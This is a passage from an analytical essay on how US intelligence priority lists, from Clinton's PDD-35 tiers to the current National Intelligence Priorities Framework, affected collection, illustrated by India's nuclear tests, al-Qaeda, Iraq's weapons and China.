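Tier 0 was for crises, including direct or immediate threats to American interests, places where US forces were at risk or might soon be sent, and any other foreign situation that called for urgent decisions. Tier 1A named Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Russia and China. Clinton told the DCI to assign enough collectors and analysts to these countries to judge their capabilities and intentions. Tier 1B held problems that crossed borders, such as terrorism, drugs, organised crime and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An interagency group was to meet at least once a quarter to recommend subjects for Tier 0, and to review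 Tiers 1A and 1B once a year. Clinton's advisers gave top priority to the passing crises that Montague's colleagues had tried to keep off their list.

The directive was much vaguer about lower priorities. According to the newsletter, the tiers were not meant to be complete, because the government had "many other important intelligence needs" that also required collection and production. The DCI was to work these out with the agencies' customers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which did not have the text, tried to reconstruct the rest from published reports. Its *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements* describes Tier 4 as countries of virtually no interest to the United States and reports that the directive identifies targets the agencies will not collect against. If FAS is right, this was an unusual priority list, since the CIA's inspectors had found in 1966 that officials never used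 the PNIOs to justify closing anything.

The public learned only the outline of the directive. Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, told reporters on 10 March 1995 that it was classified and was meant to give the agencies "clearer signals" about what their chief customers needed. In September 1997, after the agencies had worked under the secret version for two and a half years, Clinton named his top three priorities in a speech at the CIA: support for American troops and operations, intelligence on hostile countries, and protection from threats such as terrorists and drug traffickers.

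Vice Admiral Michael McConnell, the NSA's director, wrote in his introduction to the newsletter's excerpts that the directive should guide collection, analysis and the allocation of resources, and that every employee needed to know its provisions. The only specific change he asked for was that staff update briefings, background papers and mission statements "to reflect a focus consistent with the Directive". His introduction is good evidence that the list reached the workforce of a major collector, which no one could say of the PNIOs. But he was asking staff to change how they described their work, so a researcher who compared the NSA's mission statements from before and after October 1995 would see a change even if collection had stayed the same.

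### "Tasking is additive"

In early May 1995, two months after Clinton signed PDD-35, Lieutenant General James Clapper met the Aspin-Brown Commission at a CIA training site in Virginia. Clapper directed the Defense Intelligence Agency and would become DNI in 2010. The president and Congress had set up the commission to review the intelligence agencies after two embarrassments: the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia in 1993, and the discovery in 1994 that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had been spying for Moscow. Loch Johnson, an aide to the commission's chairman, attended the meeting and recalls in *Intelligence Collection Priorities in an Age of Renewed Superpower Conflict* that Clapper complained that "tasking is additive" and said he would welcome the day when someone told his agency what it could stop doing.

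Clapper ran one of the agencies that had to carry out the new directive. If PDD-35 did identify targets to ignore, this had not yet reduced his workload. He may have been speaking from long experience rather than about the new list, and agency heads who appear before a review commission have a reason to sound overworked. But former DCI Robert Gates also told the commission that the agencies were "overwhelmed already".

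The most detailed study of the tiers from that time appears to reach a different conclusion. In April 1996 the House Intelligence Committee's *IC21*, a staff review of the whole intelligence system, reported that PDD-35 "has begun to drive" collection and production at the expense of subjects in the lower tiers. Many agencies were rushing to meet the top requirements and ignoring others, even those they were better equipped to meet. Each assumed that another organization, perhaps the State Department or the service that monitored foreign broadcasts, was keeping a minimal watch on the rest. But both of these were shrinking too, and the broadcast monitors were also concentrating on the top tiers.

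A working priority list should reduce effort on low-ranked subjects, and this is the clearest claim in the American record that one did. Bundy, Heffter and Montague had given no example of such a reduction. But the House staff gave no figures and did not say which agencies had abandoned which subjects. They warned of "another Rwanda or Somalia", meaning a country with little or no coverage that suddenly became a top concern, but both those crises came before the directive. Budgets were also falling, and an agency that loses staff will cut its least urgent work with or without a list. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee told the Speaker of the House, in a note printed at the front of the volume, that the study did not represent the views of all the members.

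Clapper and the House Intelligence Committee's staff could both have been right. Nobody told managers what to stop, so each of them quietly neglected whatever seemed least likely to matter, and nobody tracked what was being neglected overall. The staff found that the agencies had no way to guarantee even basic coverage across all the tiers. They recommended continuously reviewing what the agencies could collect and analyse on every subject, then making particular offices responsible for particular low-ranked countries. This would require those offices to watch their countries even when no policymaker was asking about them, without raising the countries' rank.

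The staff thought the tiers had less effect on budgets. Eighteen "Issue Coordinators", most of them senior intelligence officers, consulted more than 100 high-level customers for the reviews of needs they published in November 1995. But many of the coordinators knew little about budgets and had too few staff to learn, so they depended on the managers who ran the collection programmes. The staff concluded that the agencies budgeted for their systems rather than for the information policymakers wanted. FAS reports that the budget request for fiscal 1997 moved some funds toward top priorities such as military support and counter-proliferation, but doesn't say how much. The tiers may therefore have changed people's daily work well before they changed what the agencies bought.

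### India: a high-ranking question in a country that was not on the list

A subject's rank can be hard to determine, as India's nuclear programme shows. Proliferation was in Tier 1B, so an Indian nuclear test fell under one of the president's stated priorities, but India was not one of the six countries in Tier 1A. A collector choosing between an Indian test site and a routine question about Cuba could have cited the list to justify either choice.

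After the tests, DCI George Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why there had been no warning. Jeremiah's report is secret, but he described its main points to reporters on 2 June 1998. He recommended that the agencies change their collection priorities so that important issues within individual countries could "compete more evenly with the rogue states", on which the agencies collected intelligence on every subject. He evidently thought a country's rank had counted for more than the importance of the issue. Heffter had made a similar criticism of the clandestine target lists of the 1950s.

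Jeremiah told a reporter that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task at the time of the tests. For his review, he put ten analysts on the problem for about five days, with three people to support them. Looking back over everything, they began to piece together signs that something might be going on. The same work would have taken the regular analyst about ten working weeks, even with nothing else to do. The reviewers also knew what they were looking for. An analyst in May 1998 would have had to recognise that the last few days were unusual, when India had been active at its test sites throughout the 1990s.

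Jeremiah gave at least as much weight to a mindset that policymakers shared with the agencies as he gave to the ranking. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had said in its election platform that it would make India a nuclear power, but Americans assumed that it would behave like a Western party and reconsider once in office. He also credited the Indians with effective concealment, and when asked whether the surprise was more an American failure or an Indian success, he said "about equal". He complained too that each collection system worked separately and that nobody below the DCI and his deputy could make the agencies carry out the DCI's priorities. A higher rank for India would have done little to change the mindset or overcome the concealment.

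In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet admitted that "we did not get it right" and accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations. Congress had already legislated for some of the most important ones in 1996, but Best pointed out in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998) that the government had been slow to fill key positions the law required.

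The agencies had also missed India's first test, in May 1974. Two months later, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* attributed the failure to the Indian programme's low priority for collectors and to poor communication between collectors and analysts. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, reporting on the subject "fell off" in the 20 months before the test. The Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* calls the official explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". The government replaced its list of priorities at least twice between those years.

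Low priority seems a more convincing explanation for the failure to anticipate India's 1974 nuclear test, because agencies had been producing less intelligence on India while policymakers showed no urgency. But a higher priority might not have prevented that failure either. In early 1972, the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned that India could prepare an underground test without American intelligence detecting it.

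### Al-Qaeda: three years in Tier 0

Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser in 1995, told the congressional investigators that PDD-35 ranked terrorism behind only support for troops in the field and a small number of threatening states. After al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998, the DCI made Osama bin Laden's network a Tier 0 priority, and no foreign subject ranked higher in the three years before the attacks of 2001.

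The effort against terrorism did grow. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a unit of ten to fifteen people to follow bin Laden in 1996, and on 10 September 2001 it had thirty-five to forty. A similar FBI unit, created in 1999, had about nineteen. The Joint Inquiry concluded that the number of people working on terrorism across the agencies rose steadily while total staffing fell, although the details were imprecise. One would expect such relative growth if a priority list steered effort. But a series of attacks in the same years would have drawn people to the subject anyway, and the CIA created its bin Laden unit two years before he reached Tier 0, when many officials still thought of him as a financier. The published totals do not show how much of the CIA unit's growth came after August 1998.

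In December 1998 Tenet tried to add force to the ranking with a memorandum saying that "we are at war" with bin Laden and that he wanted "no resources or people spared", in the CIA or the other agencies. He addressed it to senior CIA managers and to two officials who helped him with the other agencies and with military support. Some senior managers at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency knew of it, but the head of counterterrorism at the FBI told the investigators that he "was not specifically aware" of any declaration of war. The 9/11 Commission, the independent body that reported in 2004, judged that the memorandum did little overall to mobilise the CIA or the rest of the intelligence community.

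It had some effect within the CIA. Early in 1999 Tenet ordered a review of the agency's strategy, which led to a new operational plan called "The Plan". The Counterterrorist Center brought in experienced officers, sought recruits who spoke the languages of the Middle East and South Asia, and started an eight-week course in counterterrorist operations. The investigators considered this the agencies' strongest response to bin Laden before the attacks. The difference between the CIA and the FBI fits the inspectors' 1966 observation that a priority matters most when it comes from a manager with direct authority over the people who must act on it.

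The agencies' other demands continued. Tenet told Congress that 1998 had also brought the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and the fifth year of round-the-clock support to Operation Southern Watch, the American air patrols over southern Iraq. Both were priorities under PDD-35. Troops at risk were in Tier 0 along with bin Laden, so a manager could not use the list to decide whether to move an analyst from one to the other.

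Many intelligence officials told the investigators that the process for setting priorities was so broad as to be meaningless. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said it "never really gave good systematic, timely guidance" on national priorities. Stephen Hadley, who became deputy national security adviser in 2001, recalled hearing during the presidential transition that PDD-35 had not worked as a way to communicate changing priorities. These witnesses were explaining a catastrophe that had happened on their watch, so blaming the list was convenient. But they had served different presidents and had little reason to coordinate their stories.

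The ranking set general priorities, but nobody had asked the important, more specific question of how terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The agencies knew that Algerian terrorists had planned to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and there had been other reports of such plots. The investigators found no evidence that analysts had catalogued this information or sent requirements to collectors for more. The Counterterrorist Center had forty analysts for terrorism worldwide, and only one of its five analytic branches worked on terrorist tactics. The only tactic it had studied in depth was the use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

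The aircraft plots may be an exception to the 1966 inspectors' finding that no failure came from a lack of requirements. The Tier 0 ranking did not produce a requirement about such plots. One might have led an officer to ask a source about flight training, or it might have sat in a file with hundreds of others.

Poor access also limited the agencies. According to Sandy Berger, Clinton's second national security adviser, the CIA had kept no significant sources in Afghanistan after 1989. The United States also had no official presence there. Three years is a short time to place a spy close to the leaders of a small, suspicious organisation. The Joint Inquiry found that the agencies had amassed a great deal of valuable intelligence about bin Laden, but none of it identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. Some of it was still clearly relevant, especially when taken together,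 so the agencies lacked more than access.

### Iraq: the right country and the wrong kind of collection

Iraq's weapons programmes ranked high under two headings, since Iraq was a Tier 1A country and proliferation was in Tier 1B. No administration between 1995 and 2003 neglected them. Johnson even argues that officials exaggerated the danger from Iraq throughout those years, when they should have been tightening airliner security.

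A country's high rank does not show which questions about it collectors were trying to answer. An intercept operator who warned pilots over southern Iraq about air-defence radars was doing essential work on a Tier 1A country, for Tier 0 reasons, but was unlikely to learn whether a laboratory was making anthrax. His hours would still have counted as attention to Iraq in any total of effort by country. UN weapons inspectors could visit suspect sites, but they left Iraq in December 1998, and more satellite photography could not fully replace inspections inside the buildings.

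The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed analysts for holding too firmly to their assumptions, and collectors for giving them very little to work with, much of it worthless or misleading. To improve collection, it mainly recommended that the new DNI manage the different collection systems as a single enterprise, with a common strategy for important targets. Jeremiah had wanted the same in 1998, when he asked the agencies to task their collection as a "system of systems", and the House staff had complained in 1996 that nobody managed collection across the different methods. All three inquiries saw a need for someone to decide which system should pursue which part of a problem, which a ranking of subjects does not do.

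Iraq also shows a risk of high priorities that India and al-Qaeda do not. When policymakers keep asking about a subject, analysts have to write something, even if their information is years old. They may produce a confident report based on little evidence, where a lower-ranked subject might get no report at all. The 1966 inspectors had seen a milder version of this problem with Cuba, where urgent requirements brought in many poor reports. Iraq's rank cannot be said to have caused the wrong estimates, since the analysts' assumptions went back to weapons that Iraq had possessed before 1991. But a scoring system that counted reports on priority subjects would have given the agencies a high mark for Iraq in 2002.

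### Which failures a list could prevent

| Surprise | Rank | Effort | Main explanations in the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear tests, 1998 | Proliferation in Tier 1B; India not in Tier 1A | One analyst regularly assigned | Assumptions about the BJP, Indian concealment, uncoordinated collection and a bias toward rogue states |
| Al-Qaeda's attacks, 2001 | Terrorism in Tier 1B; bin Laden in Tier 0 from 1998 | Growing, but small beside the threat | Competing demands, vague priorities, little strategic analysis and poor coordination |
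| Iraq's weapons, 2003 | Iraq in Tier 1A; proliferation in Tier 1B | Constant attention, some of it for air patrols | Fixed assumptions and very little reliable information |

The surprises involved three kinds of failure, which need different remedies. First, a government can rank a subject too low, and India's absence from Tier 1A is the nearest example here. Revising the list could fix that if collectors follow it. Second, a government can rank a subject high without supplying the resources, as happened to some extent with al-Qaeda. A higher ranking would not have helped, because bin Laden was already in Tier 0. Someone with power over budgets and postings had to move people from other work. Third, agencies can rank a subject high and work hard on it but lack access, as with Iraq's weapons. They then need new sources or methods, which may take years to develop. Until they have them, their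 most useful report may be one that says plainly how little they know.

One way to tell a lack of people from a lack of access is to ask what additional analysts could have done with the information already in hand. Jeremiah tried this in the Indian case, and ten analysts found signs that one had missed. A larger team on al-Qaeda might have connected reports that the agencies already held, but it could not have found the date and target of an attack, which no report contained. More analysts on Iraq would mostly have reread the same bad reports, and the number of reports might have made them more confident. The test is rough, since anyone who applies it afterwards knows the answer, but it suggests that priority rank was a secondary cause in all three cases.

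Richard Betts's suggestion that priority lists come close to predicting failures does not fit al-Qaeda and Iraq well, because both were at or near the top. It fits Rwanda and Somalia better.

### The surprises that did not happen

Inquiries offer a biased sample of cases because governments don't appoint commissions to find out why no surprise occurred. This bias can make a priority list look either better or worse than it is.

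Suppose that a government ranks 20 subjects high and 80 low, and that the list has no effect. The agencies are surprised on 10 per cent of the subjects in each group, or two high-ranked subjects and eight low-ranked ones. Someone who reads the inquiries into all ten surprises will notice that eight concern low-ranked subjects, and may well recommend a higher rank for everything. Now suppose that the list works, and the agencies are surprised on only one of the 20 high-ranked subjects (5 per cent) but 16 of the 80 low-ranked ones (20 per cent). Most of the 16 concern places the public has never heard of, and Congress investigates only one of them, along with the high-ranked failure. Half of the inquiries now concern a top priority, so the list appears useless, although a high-ranked subject was only a quarter as likely to produce a surprise. A reader would need to know how many subjects at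 each rank caused no surprise to distinguish the two cases, and inquiries do not count those subjects.

The successes are also mostly secret. In his statement on India, Tenet said American intelligence protected lives "day in and day out", from Bosnia to Pakistan, but gave no example that an outsider could check.

Reports about failures mention in passing a few cases in which a raised priority may have moved effort in time. The best candidate is al-Qaeda. According to Tenet's testimony, in the spring and summer of 2001 the CIA, the FBI and foreign services thwarted attacks on the American embassies in Paris and Yemen and on facilities in Saudi Arabia, as well as plans to kidnap Americans. They approached twenty countries with specific targets for disruption. Bin Laden had then been in Tier 0 for almost three years, long enough for the Counterterrorist Center to have gained officers and partners.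 Historians might now cite Tier 0 as proof that priorities work if the September plot had also collapsed, but the campaign to break up al-Qaeda cells had begun in about 1997, before bin Laden was moved to Tier 0. The testimony also comes from Tenet, who was responsible for the agencies' performance.

In another near success, the agencies watched the Indian test site closely late in 1995, and American officials confronted the Indian government with what they had seen. Jeremiah thought this had probably averted a test in 1995 and 1996. The NSA newsletter of October 1995 confirms that India was not in Tier 1A then either, so the agencies had given warning about a country outside that tier less than three years before they failed to warn of India's tests. Either the interagency group had temporarily raised the issue's priority, or collectors found the preparations without India having a high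 rank. The success also made later warning harder, because the Indians learned which signs the Americans looked for and took care to hide them.

The clearest case of agencies shifting effort without a crisis is environmental intelligence, which hardly any intelligence officer wanted to work on. One clandestine officer asked whether he was supposed to "creep around Patagonia counting the number of blind rabbits". As a senator in 1990, Al Gore had asked the CIA whether its satellites could help to study environmental change. After he became vice president in 1993, he raised the matter at National Security Council meetings, sometimes to audible groans from military officers. According to Johnson, Clinton then agreed to declassify more than 800,000 satellite photographs, the DCI created an environmental centre at the CIA, and the agencies gave about 1 per cent of their satellite collection capacity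 to MEDEA, a programme in which outside scientists helped the CIA to think about environmental dangers.

No attack or war forced this change, so shared events are a less likely explanation than they are for terrorism. For most of its life, the work also depended on who supported it. MEDEA lost momentum under George W. Bush and revived from 2008 with support from a Democratic Congress and then the Obama administration. However, the CIA had ended it by May 2015, while Obama was still president. Johnson credits Gore's persistence and lobbying by Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA analyst, and does not report that the subject was ever placed in a high priority tier.

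## Rules, spending and leaked records: the present US framework

Clinton's tiers lasted until 24 February 2003, when President George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directive 26, which created the present system, the NIPF. In NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article in a staff newsletter, the agency's representative on the NIPF working group called the new process "much more dynamic" than the old one. The new process used a matrix that linked intelligence issues to particular countries or organisations. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave the newsletter to journalists in 2013 along with other files, and The Intercept's *NIPF* (2018) made the article public.

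The matrix could fix one fault of the tiers. Under PDD-35, a collector could not tell how an Indian nuclear test ranked against a routine question about Cuba, because India was outside Tier 1A but proliferation was in Tier 1B. A matrix can rank each pairing of a country and an issue separately, so nuclear weapons in India could be near the top and Indian farm policy near the bottom. Jeremiah had recommended something similar after the 1998 tests.

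### How a topic gets its rank

Intelligence Community Directive 204 sets the rules for filling in the matrix. The latest version, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is dated 7 January 2021. Under it, the president and the national security adviser decide the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies submit what they want covered. So do the National Intelligence Managers, who each oversee a region or subject, and the functional managers, who each oversee a type of intelligence work, such as signals intelligence.

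A senior official called an Intelligence Topic Expert then weighs the competing requests within one topic and recommends priorities to the DNI. The DNI's deputy for mission integration runs the process and also makes recommendations, including "areas for de-emphasis". Only the DNI can change a priority, and may do so on instructions from the president or the national security adviser, after a routine review, or at any time if a new problem emerges.

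The agencies still help write the list, since they recommend priorities and can nominate their own senior officers as topic experts. These experts settle disputes within their topics, but the directive does not require them to weigh their topics against others. For example, an expert on missile proliferation can decide which country's missiles matter most without considering what work on terrorism the agencies would have to give up.

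Agencies must attach a common NIPF code to their collection requirements and programmes of analysis. They must also take the priorities into account when they set budgets and assign collectors and analysts. ODNI tracks the results through the Library of National Intelligence, a central store of the reports that agencies circulate. The DNI reports to the president each year on how well the agencies have responded.

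The codes address Montague's old complaint about the gap between objectives and requirements, because anyone can now trace a requirement to its priority. But people can still do what Heffter suspected, which is to think of their questions first and find an objective afterwards. The codes also make relabelling easy, since an analyst can enter a new code for the same work.

The DNI also has more power over money than Colby had. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) lists both managing the allocation of national intelligence funds and setting priorities for collection and analysis among the DNI's duties. One of Colby's staff had complained that those two jobs were never connected. One office is now responsible for both, at least on paper, though most of the agencies still belong to other departments.

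### What the directive stopped requiring

ODNI has issued Directive 204 three times, and the duties it places on agencies have become looser.

| Subject | September 2007 | January 2015 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the list | Twice a year | Yearly, with quarterly reviews | No fixed interval |
| Money and staff | Agencies allocate resources "consistent with" the priorities and their own missions | Agency heads ensure that the priorities inform budgets and allocation | Much the same as in 2015 |
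| What agency heads report | Their coverage of the priorities | What they changed in collection and analysis because priorities had changed | No yearly report of changes; ODNI evaluates how agencies respond |

Under ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), the president approved the topics twice a year, after a committee of cabinet-level officials had reviewed them. The DNI's chief financial officer had to make sure that the budget reflected them. A requirement that spending be "consistent with" priorities is stricter than one that it be "informed by" them, because a manager can take a priority into account and still spend the money elsewhere. But the 2007 version also let agencies consider their own missions, which left the defence agencies free to serve the Pentagon first.

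The January 2015 version of ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* required agency heads to identify each year the adjustments they had made "in response to changes in national intelligence priorities". This requirement was better suited to showing whether the list had any effect. James Clapper, the DNI who issued this version, had complained in 1995 that "tasking is additive". If managers answered honestly, their reports would show what grew and what shrank after each revision, but they also had an obvious reason to list changes they would have made anyway. The reports are secret, and the 2021 version no longer requires them.

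ODNI does not appear to have replaced the 2021 version of Directive 204. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still dated it 7 January 2021 in a July 2026 copy, although the list records several other directives that the DNI issued, amended or withdrew in 2025. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, on a now-archived website, also includes Directive 204, under a notice that all its policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". A DNI can put new rules into a policy memorandum before revising a directive, so an unpublished change is possible. Jay Clayton became DNI in the summer of 2026, and in September ODNI still had the mission integration office that Directive 204 puts in charge of the list.

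### Redirecting collectors by message

In 2025, officials changed what agencies were to collect without, as far as the public record shows, changing the matrix. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May that several senior officials under Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, had sent agency heads a "collection emphasis message" about Greenland. The report, which To Vima ran as *U.S. Orders Intelligence Agencies to Step Up Spying on Greenland*, relied on two people familiar with the effort. The message told agencies including the CIA and the NSA to learn more about Greenland's independence movement and local attitudes to American mining, and to identify people in Greenland and Denmark who supported American aims. Gabbard condemned the leak and did not deny that the message existed.

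Two former intelligence officials told the newspaper that Greenland had not been a major target before. President Trump had been talking openly about acquiring the island for months, so the order directly followed his wishes. This reverses the problem that Raborn and Colby faced, because the policymaker's interest was obvious and officials needed only a quick way to pass it on. It is not known whether any agency then reassigned an officer or a satellite.

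Gabbard claimed a larger shift toward the southern border. According to ODNI's *First 100 Days* (2025), she "redirected" intelligence efforts toward securing it and told the National Counterterrorism Center, part of her own office, to concentrate resources on drug cartels. The center had provided leads on about 750 people in the United States with ties to three criminal groups. Three weeks later, she said her office was focusing on collecting information about cartels, according to Machi's *ODNI ‘Ramping Up’ Data Collection On Cartels*, reported from a conference in St. Louis.

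Gabbard, as DNI, gave the order to a center she runs, and the CIA's inspectors had found in 1966 that orders of this kind were effective, so it probably redirected some work. But ODNI gave no figure for the period before the order and named no work that the center had stopped. Part of the change was also in labelling. Trump had designated the cartels as terrorist organisations, and Gabbard had expanded counterterrorism to include counternarcotics. An officer who tracked a cartel in both December and April could therefore have been counted under counternarcotics first and counterterrorism later while doing the same work.

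### A priority as permission to collect

US government rules now make signals intelligence collection depend on priorities, an effect the Cold War lists are not known to have had. The change began with the Snowden leaks. In January 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which put new limits on signals intelligence and told officials to prefer feasible alternatives to it. Clapper's 2015 version of Directive 204 adopted part of this policy. Those setting priorities could no longer rely on a subject's importance alone. They also had to consider the value of signals intelligence activities and the damage that exposure could do to foreign policy, commerce, privacy and sources, among other interests.

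DNI John Ratcliffe removed every reference to PPD-28 from Directive 204 on 7 January 2021, two weeks before the Trump administration left office. His version requires consideration only of the risks of exposing the priorities themselves. The Federation of American Scientists asked whether Trump had quietly cancelled PPD-28. Lauren Frost, an ODNI spokeswoman, replied that it was "still in effect and adhered to" by the agencies, but ODNI did not explain the deletion. The legal effect was probably small, since a DNI cannot repeal a president's directive by leaving it out of his own. But managers who worked only from Directive 204 would no longer have been reminded of PPD-28.

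President Biden went further in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, issued as part of an agreement with the European Union on transfers of personal data. A summary on LegisTrack, an unofficial website, describes the process. The DNI must obtain an assessment of the priorities from the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official in the DNI's own office, before presenting the NIPF to the president. The officer checks that the priorities respect privacy and don't serve prohibited aims, such as suppressing dissent or giving American companies a competitive advantage. Agencies may then collect signals intelligence only when necessary to advance a validated priority, and they must consider less intrusive methods.

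Suppose the NSA wants to intercept the calls of a foreign mining ministry. Under the PNIOs, mining's absence from the list would have given a manager one more reason to refuse. Under the order, the agency should not collect the calls unless it can connect them to a validated priority. Being on the list matters more here than rank, since a low-ranked topic can also be validated. Rank can still count, because the order requires collection to be proportionate to the importance of the priority it serves. Intercepting a whole country's calls for a minor topic should fail that test, even if a narrower intercept would pass.

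The order lets the president or the head of an agency set a priority directly when a new or changing need leaves no time for the usual process, applying the same criteria as far as feasible. The officer who reviews the list cannot veto it. If the DNI disagrees with the officer's assessment, he sends it to the president along with his own views.

The broader the priorities are, the less the rule restricts collectors. A list as broad as the PNIOs of 1965 would allow collection on almost any subject. The rule also gives agencies a new reason to lengthen the list, since leaving a subject off could remove the legal basis for interception as well as the case for funding. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened, because the matrix is secret.

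Human spies and satellite photography fall outside the order. In September 2026 ODNI's *Accountability* still described the order's procedure for complaints from foreigners, which suggests that the order remained in force. It gives no example of an agency stopping an intercept for lack of a validated priority. The rule is good evidence that a priority can affect what agencies are allowed to collect, but it provides little evidence of how often this has happened.

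### The leaked records of 2013

Snowden's files also gave the public a rare view of both the priority rankings and the spending. In August 2013 *Der Spiegel* described a list of American intelligence priorities dated that April. The list graded subjects from 1, the highest interest, to 5. China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and Afghanistan were among the top targets. Germany was in the middle, level with France and Japan. Germany's foreign policy and economic stability rated a 3 and its arms exports a 4, while countries such as Laos and Nepal were of almost no interest.

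Germany also shows that a middling rank gives a target little protection. That October, *Der Spiegel* reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone had been on an NSA target list since 2002, before the NIPF existed. The White House said it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but it did not say that it never had. A German prosecutor closed his investigation in 2015 for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. If the report was right, the NSA kept a very sensitive operation going for a decade against a country whose politics rated only a 3, and ended it only after a scandal. Obama announced in January 2014 that he would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose.

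In August 2013, Barton Gellman and Greg Miller described the fiscal 2013 intelligence budget request in *The Washington Post*. The request totaled $52.6 billion, about twice the estimated intelligence budget of 2001, and divided the money among five missions.

| Mission | Approximate request, fiscal 2013 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Warning leaders about critical events abroad | $20 billion | 39% |
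| Combating terrorism | $17 billion | 33% |
| Stopping the spread of illicit weapons | $7 billion | 13% |
| Cyber operations | $4 billion | 8% |
| Defending against foreign espionage | $4 billion | 7% |

Terrorism, which came first among the missions in the document, had a third of the money and about a quarter of the workforce. Effort had clearly shifted heavily toward terrorism since the 1990s. But bin Laden had reached Tier 0 in 1998, and the large increase came only after the attacks of 2001. Because the total budget doubled, the agencies could pay for much of the growth without cutting anything.

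Nobody can match this table to the ranks that *Der Spiegel* described, because the budget sorted money by mission while the matrix sorts subjects by country and issue. Work on China could fall under any of the five missions, though much of it probably fell under the first, which was very broad. Satellites that served several subjects at once also raised the old problem of how to divide their cost.

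The budget document also contained scores like Colby's. In 2011, it said, the agencies had made at least "moderate progress" on 38 of their 50 top gaps in knowledge about terrorism (76 per cent). That is slightly better than the two-thirds that the KIQ officers awarded in 1976, and it is open to the same objections. The results on North Korea were worse. Although the United States had surrounded the country with sensors, the document listed five critical gaps in what the agencies knew about its nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea's high rank may have brought funding for the sensors without getting anyone close to the people who made the decisions.

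An older file in the same leak is better evidence of choices. In November 2013 *The New York Times* published the NSA's strategic mission list of January 2007, which the agency had drawn up partly from the NIPF. For each mission, the list named focus areas, which the NSA's collectors had to cover, and "accepted risks", which were important targets that the agency had decided not to emphasise because they were too difficult or because it needed the resources elsewhere. None of the PNIOs identified accepted risks in this way. Clapper had asked for this kind of instruction in 1995, though here it came from an agency's own director. The list is still only a plan, and the NSA may have been doing little about the accepted risks before it was written. But it suggests that national priorities lead to real choices between targets when a manager who commands the collectors rewrites those priorities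 as instructions for them.

### China: high rank first, money later

China is the best recent case for testing the list, since several public statements describe how its share of effort changed.

| Date | China's rank or share |
|---|---|
| March 1995 | One of six countries in Tier 1A |
| January 2007 | One of six "enduring targets" on the NSA's mission list |
| April 2013 | Among the top targets on the list that *Der Spiegel* described |
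| September 2020 | House Intelligence Committee finds that the agencies have not adapted enough to China's rise |
| October 2021 | CIA announces a China Mission Center |
| January 2024 | CIA director reports that China's share of the agency's budget has more than doubled in two years |
| September 2024 | He puts the share at about 20 per cent |

The House Intelligence Committee spent about two years reviewing how well the agencies covered China. Its staff read thousands of assessments and interviewed officers across the agencies. In its public summary, the committee warned that the United States would fail to compete with China unless the agencies significantly realigned their resources. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, blamed the shift to counterterrorism after September 2001, during which skills for studying other powers had faded. The committee had approved the agencies' budgets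 throughout those years, so it had a reason to blame the agencies' choices before its own. But its finding is hard to dismiss, because the CIA's inspectors had reached much the same view of the effort on China in 1966.

William Burns became director of the CIA in March 2021 and announced the China Mission Center that October. A mission center brings analysts, case officers and technical staff together under one manager. Burns called an increasingly adversarial Chinese government the most important geopolitical threat of the century. He gave no other country its own center and merged those for Iran and Korea back into regional ones. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2024, he wrote that the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget focused on China over the previous two years and was hiring and training more Mandarin speakers. In September 2024, he said that spending on China had roughly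 tripled in three years and now made up about 20 per cent of the budget.

The public record rarely shows a change this large for any priority, and in this case another priority lost resources. The Associated Press reported in August 2022 that the agencies were moving hundreds of officers to jobs focused on China, including some who had been working on terrorism. David Cohen, the CIA's deputy director, had told the leaders of its counterterrorism center that money and people would increasingly shift to work on China. The Cold War officers' accounts contain no example of such a shift.

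The effect on the rest of the agency's spending is less clear. If the tripling refers to China's share of the budget, that share started at about 7 per cent (20 ÷ 3). The whole national intelligence budget rose by 26 per cent, from $60.8 billion in fiscal 2021 to $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. If the CIA's budget grew at the same rate, every $100 it had in 2021 would have become $126 in 2024. Spending on China would have risen from $7 to $25, and spending on everything else from $93 to $101, which is an increase in dollars but a decrease after inflation. The CIA's actual total is secret and may have grown faster or slower.

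The 20 per cent figure also depends on what the CIA counted. Burns wrote of competing with China everywhere from Latin America to Africa. A case officer in Nairobi who had always reported on Kenyan ports might be included in the total once a Chinese company began building one. Her inclusion would reflect a real change in collection if she began asking different questions, but otherwise the CIA would only have reclassified her existing work.

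A rise in China's overall rank cannot explain the growth, because China had been at or near the top since at least 1995. Other changes to the list might still have contributed, though nobody outside the government can check. Officials may have raised particular cells in the matrix, such as Chinese semiconductors or biotechnology, without changing the country's overall rank. They may also have lowered terrorism, which would have made China a higher priority by comparison.

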